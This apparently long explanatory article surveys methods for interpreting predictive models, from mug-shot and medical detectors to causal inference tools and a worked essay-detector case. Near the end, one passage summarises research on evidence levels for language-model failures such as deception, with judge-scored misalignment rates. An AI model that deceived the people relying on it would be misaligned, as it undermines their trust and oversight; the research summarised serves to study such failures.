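Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict from a mug shot alone whether judges in a North Carolina county would jail a defendant until trial. Judges jailed about 23% of defendants overall, and the rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail than for the quarter with the lowest. Known influences such as age, race and attractiveness explained only 22% of the variation in the predictions, so the network seemed to have found something new.

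Saliency maps did not help identify it. When the researchers tried one on a network that estimates age, the map highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would not have shown how a highlighted part had to change to alter the prediction. The researchers therefore used an image generator to alter faces so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell while the face still looked real.

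Paid participants saw pairs of these altered faces and guessed which one the network rated more likely to go to jail. With feedback, their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. When they described the differences, many mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. Other participants then rated mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants noticed how heavy or round the face was.

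Both features also predicted judges' decisions. The jailing rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the heaviest-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced. The main findings held up in 19,009 further cases that the researchers had left untouched until a journal accepted their article.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also took a first step towards testing the cause. In a laboratory experiment, they asked participants to act as judges and showed them criminal records alongside faces randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed or heavy. Participants chose jail more often for people who looked less well-groomed or had thinner faces. The alterations therefore affected their decisions, but the participants were not judges and the decisions were hypothetical. An alteration meant to change grooming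 may also have changed something else in the face. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether either feature affects real judges.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used a similar method but asked experts to interpret the changes. They studied detectors for eight targets, including cataracts, high blood pressure and smoking, in chest X-rays and photographs of the eye and retina. An image generator produced versions of each image that differed in one visual attribute, and the researchers kept the attributes that most changed the detector's output. A panel of medical specialists, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each attribute was and why it might help the detector.

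Some attributes matched signs that doctors already use, such as an enlarged heart, which suggests the method can find real signs of disease. Others pointed to confounding. Eye makeup made a detector more likely to predict low haemoglobin, probably because women wear more makeup and have less haemoglobin on average. Underexposed X-rays made another detector more likely to predict an abnormality, possibly because hospitals use different equipment for very ill patients. The panel also saw differences between men's and women's retinas that were new to medicine.

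The altered images show what affects the detectors' scores, while the panel's conclusions are hypotheses for other studies to test. The untrained participants in the judges study have no theory to defend, so they are less likely than the expert panel to see what the researchers hope for. But unlike the experts, they may not know that eye makeup can be a proxy for sex.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

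Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes a hypothesis drawn from the internal workings of a medical detector. Goodfire studies how AI models work, and its partner Prima Mente built the detector, so the account comes from the companies themselves.

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, reads these fragments and their methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA. A classifier that uses Pleiades learnt to detect Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

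Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most. Probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades contains information about both methylation and fragment length. To find out which the classifier relied on, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to measure each feature's influence. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

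This does not prove that the classifier uses length itself, because the nine features may respond to something else that varies with length. To test length without the classifier, the team computed seven measures, such as median length, in each of 354 regions of DNA, giving 2,478 candidate features. They selected features on each of 100 resampled versions of the training data, kept the 11 chosen at least 90 times, and built a simple model from them. They tested this model on 25 people from a second cohort, alongside models built from other kinds of feature.

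| Features in the model | AUROC in the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types that the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so the association is probably not due to chance. But the interval is wide, and the model could be anything from barely useful to excellent. The intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, and 25 people are too few to show that length is the better predictor.

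Even if the association is real, the disease may not be the cause. Goodfire is interested in the hypothesis that Alzheimer's disease alters how cells package their DNA, which leaves more short fragments. Medication, another illness or sample handling could also affect fragment length. For example, if a laboratory processed patients' blood later than healthy people's blood, white blood cells could have broken down in the tube and released long pieces of DNA. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect confounders or artefacts of data collection.

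The study makes some of these alternatives less likely. Patients and controls in the Oxford group were similar in age and sex. The team also replaced each length measure with its rank among the 354 regions in the same person. This removes any handling effect that shifts all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others. The second cohort makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the first, though both could share the same difference in how patients' and controls' samples were handled.

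On data from a study of Parkinson's disease, the final model scored 0.51, no better than guessing. This suggests that the model does not detect brain disease in general. The result is evidence against sample handling as the explanation only if the Parkinson's study had a similar difference in handling between patients and controls.

A blood test needs only a stable correlate of the disease, not a cause. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and reports that validation in larger cohorts is underway.

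### Tells of machine-written text

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built text detectors in which every feature has a written description. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to detect machine-written text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations in four of its layers and had another language model describe each feature in at most 20 words.

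To check a description, the researchers had a language model read it and guess how strongly each of 50 documents activated the feature. They kept only features for which the guesses correlated above 0.7 with the true order, then used a simple regression to combine these features into a new detector. For comparison, they built detectors from a version of Gemma that had never learnt to detect machine text.

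The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 5% of human texts. The first column covers new texts from the collection used in training, and the others cover less familiar texts.

| Detector | COLING development set | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained as a detector | 98.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Labelled features from that detector | 96.7 | 49.1 | 64.5 |
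| Labelled features from ordinary Gemma | 81.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Counts of grammar and style features | 36.2 | 33.6 | 43.6 |

The detector rebuilt from the trained Gemma behaved much like the original, including its poor performance on unfamiliar texts. Features from ordinary Gemma did far better on those texts. They make a good new detector but don't explain what the original had learnt. Wikipedia articles and scientific preprints appear in both the training and test collections, so the unfamiliar texts were not entirely new.

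Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions match what affects the score. They had a language model rewrite a text to remove one described feature, then compared the change in score with the feature's calculated contribution. Among features with good descriptions, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.81 for academic peer reviews and between 0.41 and 0.62 for general text. The correlation may be lower for general text because some of its features, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, are hard to remove without changing everything else.

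A description can pass the automatic check and still be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the collection, the description "the word Tom" will get a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers found about half of the descriptions almost exactly right and the rest too broad to varying degrees.

The most predictive features in peer reviews were very specific:

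| Feature | Human reviews containing it | Machine reviews containing it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 (Llama) |
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 (GPT-4o) |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" when giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |

All the detectors trained on peer reviews scored almost perfectly, which Dugan and colleagues take as a sign of confounders or other peculiarities in the dataset. In general text, some of the strongest features from ordinary Gemma were HTML code and software licences, which identify the kind of document rather than its author.

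Even a feature that reliably identifies a model's writing doesn't show why the model writes that way. Llama may use "thorough" so often because its instructions asked for a thorough review, because the word was common in its training data, or because people who rated its answers during training preferred ones that praised the paper. Any of these would produce the same word counts and the same detector. Researchers could test the first reason by changing the instructions and generating new reviews. To test either of the others, they would have to compare models whose training differed only in the factor being tested.

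### Chance findings and persuasive stories

Anyone who searches through enough features will find some that predict the target by chance, and can usually think of a reason for the link. If none of Goodfire's 2,478 length features had any connection with Alzheimer's disease, about 124 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. Resampling the same 81 people does little to rule out these chance findings, because a coincidence in those people will tend to recur in the resampled data.

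One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, the stricter significance threshold that Lamsaf and colleagues used in their study of artificial faces. For 2,478 features, the threshold would be about 0.00002. With 81 people, only a very strong association would pass.

Held-out data make the problem easier because researchers can search one part of the data freely, choose a few hypotheses and test only those on the rest. HypotheSAEs searches through roughly a thousand features, but Movva and colleagues tested only 20 hypotheses on new texts, so they had to correct for only those 20 and their threshold was $0.05/20=0.0025$. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that researchers who generate many hypotheses should also test many at once, instead of discarding most of them beforehand.

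Held-out data lose their value if researchers keep returning to them and adjusting the analysis. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran many models while writing their article and worried that the results on their validation data had become too optimistic, so they kept the 19,009 cases aside until the end.

A convincing story is weak evidence for a pattern because people can explain almost any result afterwards. If judges had jailed heavy-faced defendants more often instead of less, an explanation would have been just as easy to find. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare the danger to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in ink blots. They therefore had independent participants interpret the altered faces instead of doing it themselves. Many of these participants named the same features, and separate participants rated the photographs.

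When language models name the concepts and rate the labels, agreement between them is less reassuring. Joshi and colleagues note that labels can pass automatic checks even for random structure. A good label score therefore can't replace a test of whether the labelled concept predicts the target in new data.

Raters should also not know the target, or their ratings may be biased towards the hypothesis. The target can't be hidden if the text gives it away. One of the methods that Movva and colleagues compared with their own produced the hypothesis that low restaurant ratings go with reviews that express "disappointment with the overall dining experience". This hypothesis predicts the rating very well because it almost restates the rating, so it doesn't show what disappointed the customer.

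Held-out data, corrected thresholds and blind rating protect against chance and wishful thinking, but not against confounding. The link between eye makeup and low haemoglobin could pass all three checks, because it is probably a real association in the population. Researchers could compare women who wear eye makeup with women who don't to find out whether it predicts haemoglobin independently of sex.

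## How should an analyst get from an explanation to a supported claim?

An explanation can suggest a claim about causes, but to support that claim the analyst also needs knowledge of which factors affect which, measurements of possible confounders, or an experiment. Features in the same chart can need different kinds and amounts of this additional information.

### A simulation with known causes

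In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg (a co-inventor of SHAP) and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription company. They trained a model made of decision trees to predict from eight features which customers would renew, and explained the model with SHAP. Because they had written the equations that generated the data, they could compare the explanation with the true effects. The table covers five of the features.

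| Feature | What the SHAP values suggest | True effect on renewal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Ad spending | More spending, more renewals | None | The company spends more on heavy users and after product upgrades |
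| Sales calls | Weakly positive | More strongly positive | Calls lead to other interactions, which get part of the credit |
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | The same | The economy is independent of everything else that matters |

The model works well for prediction, its original purpose. A finance team that wants to forecast revenue can use the fact that customers who report bugs tend to renew. But a team that used the same chart to decide what to change would wrongly conclude that adding bugs to the product would increase renewals.

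The model's inputs don't include how much a customer needs the product, and this matters a lot for discounts. In the simulation's code, a discount ten percentage points larger multiplies the odds of renewal by about 1.04, all else equal. One extra unit of product need, about one standard deviation, multiplies them by about 3.5. Customers with low need tend to get larger discounts, so the effect of need hides the effect of the discount.

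For ad spending, the model's inputs do include the confounders, which are usage and the time since the last upgrade. But the training method favours simple models, and ad spending combines both confounders in one number, so the model partly uses it in their place. This mistake is harder to notice than the claim that bugs increase renewals, because most people would readily believe that advertising increases them.

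SHAP shows the economy's effect correctly because the economy is unrelated to the other features and to product need. With real data, an analyst can measure whether a feature correlates with the other features, but needs knowledge of the business to judge whether it is also independent of unmeasured factors.

### Double machine learning

When someone has measured the confounders, an analyst can often remove their influence. Dillon and colleagues used a method called double machine learning for ad spending. Let $T$ be ad spending, $Y$ renewal and $W$ the possible confounders. The method has three steps:

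1. Train a model to predict $T$ from $W$.
2. Train another model to predict $Y$ from $W$.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and fit a line that predicts what is left of $Y$ from what is left of $T$.

The slope of that line estimates the effect of ad spending. To see why, suppose that

$$Y=\theta T+g(W)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is the effect we want, $g$ is any function, however complicated, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Among customers with the same $W$, the average is $E[Y\mid W]=\theta E[T\mid W]+g(W)$. Subtracting this from the first equation gives

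$$Y-E[Y\mid W]=\theta\,(T-E[T\mid W])+\varepsilon,$$

and $g(W)$ has disappeared.

For example, suppose the company usually spends \$10 on ads for each customer with a certain level of usage and a certain upgrade date, and 80% of these customers renew. For unrelated reasons, it spends \$12 on some of them and \$8 on others. If 80% of each group renews, the ads make no difference.

In the simulation, double machine learning gave a $p$-value of 0.85 for ad spending. If ads had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. The method found no evidence of an effect, which is the right answer here. With real data, a high $p$-value doesn't prove there is no effect, so the analyst should check the confidence interval to see how large an effect the data are consistent with.

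The same method failed for discounts. It estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. If a hidden confounder $U$ adds $\gamma U$ to the equation for $Y$, the slope approaches

$$\theta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde T,\tilde U)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde T)},$$

where $\tilde T$ and $\tilde U$ are what is left of $T$ and $U$ after predicting them from $W$. Product need raises renewals, so $\gamma$ is positive, but it goes with smaller discounts, so the covariance is negative. The second term outweighs the small positive $\theta$. It doesn't shrink as the number of customers grows, so more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

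To find the effect of discounts, the company could offer them at random. If it can't, it may be able to use a partly random process. For example, it could email randomly chosen customers to encourage them to try a product feature, then use the email as an instrumental variable to estimate the feature's effect. It could also compare customers just above and below the cut-off for a benefit (regression discontinuity), or groups that received a change at different times (difference-in-differences). Each method has its own assumptions.

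The analyst also has to decide what belongs in $W$, and no rule of thumb can replace knowing which features affect which. Controlling for interactions would hide part of the effect of sales calls, because calls work partly through them. Dillon and colleagues generally consider it safer to control for a feature when in doubt, since leaving out a confounder can produce false effects. But controlling for a feature can produce them too. In the diabetes example, breakfast looked protective only because the calculation held blood glucose fixed, and both breakfast and diabetes raise glucose.

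### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

Suppose a treatment raises survival from 80% to 90% in mild cases of a disease and from 30% to 50% in severe ones. Half of all cases are severe. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, so 54% of treated patients survive, compared with 75% of untreated patients. The treatment looks harmful because doctors give it mostly to patients with severe cases.

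A partial dependence plot avoids this mistake by averaging over the same mix of cases each time. For an accurate model, it shows $\tfrac12(90+50)=70\%$ survival with treatment and $\tfrac12(80+30)=55\%$ without. The M-plot, which averages each option only over the patients who received it, would show 54% and 75%. The M-plot is the right plot for a claim about the data, but the partial dependence plot gives the treatment's effect.

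Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for partial dependence is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment:

$$E[Y\mid do(X=x)]=\sum_c P(C=c)\,E[Y\mid X=x,\,C=c].$$

The plot uses the model's prediction $f(x,c)$ in place of the last expectation, where $C$ stands for all the other features. It therefore shows a causal effect if the model is accurate and $C$ meets the back-door criterion. The criterion requires that no feature in $C$ be a direct or indirect effect of $X$, and that $C$ block every back-door path. A back-door path is a chain of causal arrows between $X$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X$. The other arrows can point either way. In the example, severity affects both treatment and survival, and including it in $C$ blocks the path. But if two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked,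 and including that variable can open it.

Zhao and Hastie applied this to data on 506 areas around Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices. They assumed that pollution doesn't affect the other features, such as crime, and that those features account for all confounding. Plots from three kinds of model suggested that prices hardly change as the concentration of nitrogen oxides rises, until it reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million and prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

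Most detectors can't meet the criterion, because the target causes the features. An arrow from $Y$ to $X$ is a back-door path with no variable in the middle to block it. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, a teacher can estimate from a student's grade how many hours the student worked, but raising the grade won't change those hours. For the same reason, a partial dependence plot of grammar mistakes can't show how mistakes affect authorship.

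Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. They average the change in a model's output from switching one feature on while leaving the others unchanged. A nonzero average identifies a direct cause if the model reproduces the true probabilities, no relevant variable is missing, and no feature is an effect of the target. Hidden causes can produce false positives. They consider the last condition easy to meet, since experts usually know what came before the outcome. That may be true of their example, genes and the proteins they produce, but a detector of authorship or disease works mainly from effects of what it detects. An average of zero can also be misleading, because opposite effects may cancel out.

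Even when a partial dependence plot shows an effect, it may show only part of it. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that these plots show natural direct effects, which leave out anything a feature does by changing other features. For sales calls, a plot would omit any effect that calls have through the interactions that follow them. Showing the total effect requires an explicit causal model.

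### What causal Shapley values add

Causal Shapley values include those indirect effects. Suppose a detector's score depends only on how predictable a text's wording is, and each point of predictability adds one point. An essay is 8 points more predictable than average. It also has few grammar mistakes, which alone would lead us to expect 5 extra points of predictability.

If clean grammar makes the wording predictable, setting the number of mistakes to this essay's value raises the expected score by 5. The causal Shapley values are then

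$$\phi_{\text{mistakes}}=\tfrac12(5-0)+\tfrac12(8-8)=2.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{predictability}}=\tfrac12(8-0)+\tfrac12(8-5)=5.5.$$

If the two features correlate only because a third factor affects both, changing the mistakes would not change the predictability. The causal values are then 0 and 8, which are the values marginal SHAP gives in both cases.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13°C. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season. They differed between the two days because 13°C is cool for October but mild for December.

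An analyst can use a partial causal order instead of a complete causal graph. For the bike data, Heskes and colleagues specified only that the long-term trend comes first, the season next and the weather last. They also had to specify whether features at the same level share a confounder or affect one another. But if the order is wrong, the values will be wrong too, and the output won't show the error.

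Causal Shapley values still describe the model's prediction. They show how the score would respond if someone changed a feature in the world and the change spread to other features. For a text detector, an analyst can find this out more directly by editing the text and running the detector again.

### From an explanation to a claim, step by step

Suppose a university trains a detector on 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-written essays. The detector flags an essay, and the SHAP explanation reads, "few grammar mistakes raised the score." An analyst can take eight steps from there to a supported claim:

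1. Name the kind of claim.
2. Choose an explanation that matches it.
3. Check whether the explanation is stable across methods and retrained detectors.
4. Check the raw association in new data.
5. Edit paired texts.
6. Collect data that separate the feature from its likely confounders.
7. Run an experiment or state the causal assumptions.
8. Word the report to match the evidence.

Not every claim needs all eight, but the case below goes through every step. All its numbers are invented.

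The sentence could mean that correcting mistakes raises this detector's score, that machine-written essays at this university contain fewer mistakes, or that using a chatbot leads to cleaner grammar. The analyst writes down all three readings and looks for evidence for each. The analyst can already rule out a fourth, that clean grammar makes an essay machine-written.

Marginal SHAP suits the claim about the detector. For the claim about the data, the analyst can use an M-plot or count mistakes in labelled essays. No attribution is enough to support the claim about chatbots and grammar.

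The analyst should also record how the attribution was made. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which the analyst could fill in like this:

| Item | Entry for the essay detector |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Decision trees trained on 2,000 essays; score from 0 to 100 |
| Features and display | Mistakes per 100 words, with the name of the grammar checker; signed values |
| Reference | The 2,000 training essays |
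| Value function | Marginal |
| Path or sampling method | Exact calculation for trees |
| Mathematical guarantees | Attributions sum to the score minus the average score |
| Approximation error | None from sampling |
| Sanity check | Attributions change when the team trains the detector on shuffled labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | Change in score when the top features are replaced; change in attributions after tiny edits |
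| Known problems | Mistakes correlate with how predictable the wording is |

The checklist makes an attribution reproducible and prevents some misunderstandings. For example, a reader who knows the reference can see what "few" mistakes means. But most of the items concern the calculation, so a team could complete all ten without noticing that its human essays came from exams and its machine essays from homework questions.

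**Checking stability.** The analyst retrains the detector on ten random samples of the essays, and grammar mistakes rank among the top five features in eight of the ten runs. Permutation importance also ranks grammar mistakes highly. If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their reference points and value functions, and then measuring the approximation error. A disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks. Sarpong and Commey also report that a comparison of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

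The analyst can also test the explanation method by adding a clue, such as a rare word, to the machine-written training essays. After confirming that a detector trained on these essays uses the word, the analyst checks whether the method ranks it near the top.

The analyst checks the raw association in 400 new essays whose authors are known. The 200 human essays average 2.1 mistakes per 100 words, and the 200 machine essays average 1.4. If there had been no difference, the feature might have been only a suppressor.

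The analyst makes two altered copies of each of 100 essays, adding five grammar mistakes to one and replacing words with less common synonyms in the other. The second copy serves as a control because its wording is about as hard to predict as the first's, but it has no added mistakes. The detector's score falls by an average of 12 points for the copies with mistakes and 9 for the controls. The average difference is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 10 across essays, so its standard error is $10/\sqrt{100}=1$ and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5. The detector therefore responds mainly to how predictable the wording is and only slightly to the mistakes. Where convincing edits are impossible, causal discovery of the kind Sani and colleagues used on images may help, though it requires stronger assumptions.

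An analyst can separate a feature from confounders by comparing essays of the same kind. Half of the 200 human essays came from exams and half from homework, while all the machine essays answered homework questions. The human exam essays contain 2.6 mistakes per 100 words and the human homework essays 1.6. Among homework essays, humans make only 0.2 more mistakes per 100 words than machines, so the other 0.5 of the original 0.7 gap comes from the exams.

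**Testing the cause.** The remaining gap of 0.2 may still be a wrong estimate of the chatbot's effect. The human homework came from volunteers who had kept their drafts as proof of authorship, and who may write more carefully than other students. To remove this problem, the university randomly assigns each of 200 homework questions to either a chatbot or a randomly selected student, with the same conditions for both. The students make 1.8 mistakes per 100 words and the chatbot 1.4. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using this chatbot is about 0.1 to 0.7 fewer mistakes per 100 words.

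If the university can't run the experiment, the analyst could apply double machine learning to the existing essays, with authorship as $T$, mistakes as $Y$, and the question, time limit and use of a spelling checker as $W$. The analyst would then have to state the assumption that the volunteers make as many mistakes as other students would under the same conditions. The experiment suggests that this assumption may be false.

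**Wording the report.** Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement from published papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. The university's analyst could write:

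"The detector gives higher scores to essays with predictable wording. Adding five grammar mistakes lowers the score by about 3 points more than a similar edit that adds no mistakes. When a chatbot and randomly chosen students answered homework questions under the same conditions, the chatbot made about 0.4 fewer mistakes per 100 words. These results do not show who wrote any particular essay."

### How much evidence a decision needs

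Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for research on human-like failures of language models, such as deception. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does and how often, in a given setting and according to a given evaluator. Functional evidence shows what the behaviour leads to, such as people believing something false. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

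The levels also apply to other detectors. The essay detector's false positive rate is behavioural evidence. If an experiment showed that teachers accuse more innocent students after reading an explanation about grammar, that would be functional evidence. The paired edits provide causal-mechanistic evidence, but only about how the score responds to mistakes and wording. Gupta and colleagues stress that a study can provide causal evidence without first showing any wider harm, so the levels need not be established in order.

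Even behavioural evidence depends on how analysts measure the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues scored the same language model responses with different judge models and cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Similarly, a count of grammar mistakes can depend on the grammar checker.

In their view, behavioural evidence can be enough to start monitoring or investigating a model. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting its use, and causal-mechanistic evidence is appropriate for safety arguments that must hold in new conditions. They discuss the objection that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is severe, and reply that people may sometimes have to act on weak evidence but should not describe it as settled.

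For the essay detector, the decisions and the evidence they need might look like this:

| Decision | What someone needs to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: which essays to read first | Whether the score ranks machine-written essays above human ones | The detector's results on new labelled essays (step 4) |
| Monitoring: whether the detector still works | Whether its error rates have changed | The same test, repeated regularly (step 4) |
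| Retraining: what to fix | Which features change the score, and whether they predict authorship without the confounders | Paired edits and separated data (steps 5 and 6) |
| Accusing a person | Who wrote this essay | None of the steps; drafts, notes or a conversation with the student |
| Changing policy, such as banning grammar software | What would happen after the change | An experiment or defended causal assumptions (step 7) |

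Clean grammar is weak evidence about one student. Suppose the mistakes per 100 words follow a bell curve in each group, with averages of 1.8 for students and 1.4 for the chatbot and a standard deviation of 1. The chatbot is $e^{0.24}\approx1.27$ times as likely as a student to produce an essay with 1 mistake per 100 words. A teacher who thought there was a 10% chance that a chatbot wrote the essay should raise this to about 12%. The detector's score may be stronger evidence, but it already includes the grammar, so the teacher shouldn't count the grammar again. The detector's error rate for students like this one may also be higher than its overall rate.

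Even a correct causal claim may stop being true once a policy changes. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. If a hospital sent them home because of the prediction, they would lose the care that made their risk low.

### Experiments with fraud and security analysts

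In many organisations, a detector's score, often accompanied by an explanation, goes to an analyst who makes the final decision. Experiments on fraud detection have found little evidence that the explanation improves the decision.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) compared fraud analysts' performance when they saw the transaction data alone, the data with a model's score, or the data with a score and an explanation. Analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Adding a score made them faster, with or without an explanation.

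Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to real work and found no evidence that explanations from the three popular methods they tested were useful. They warn that seemingly trivial choices in experimental design can lead to misleading conclusions about a method's usefulness.

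*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that compared eight variants of Shapley values. The researchers collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from real financial transactions and four public datasets on topics such as credit and maternal health. Each participant saw some cases with explanations and some without.

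None of the eight variants reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those with no explanation. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the best variant runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a worthwhile improvement remains possible. Accuracy depended much more on the model, and participants made far more mistakes when its score was wrong.

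Several variants did make participants more confident. With conditional SHAP, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation, while ordinary marginal SHAP had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.11). Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is concerning, but it doesn't by itself show that participants followed the model's mistakes more often.

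They also tested whether common technical measures of an explanation's quality predict how people respond to it. Higher faithfulness and stability were not associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. A good faithfulness result in the reporting checklist therefore doesn't show that analysts will understand the explanation or benefit from it.

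There is less evidence on security analysts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts with four styles of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
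| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with an optional reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The style of explanation clearly made a difference in this experiment, but every condition included an explanation, so the results can't show that any style is better than none. Each participant judged only four alerts per style. The more detailed explanations may also have helped by pointing to useful facts about the alert, such as a sender on a list of known threats, rather than by helping people understand the detector.

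Other studies include few people who do this work. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a test of an assistant for investigating possible network intrusions, 12 of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system. A security team considering explanations could run its own trial on past alerts with known outcomes, randomly showing its analysts a real explanation, an irrelevant one or none. Comparing results for the real and irrelevant explanations would show whether any benefit came from the content of the explanations or only from having more to read.
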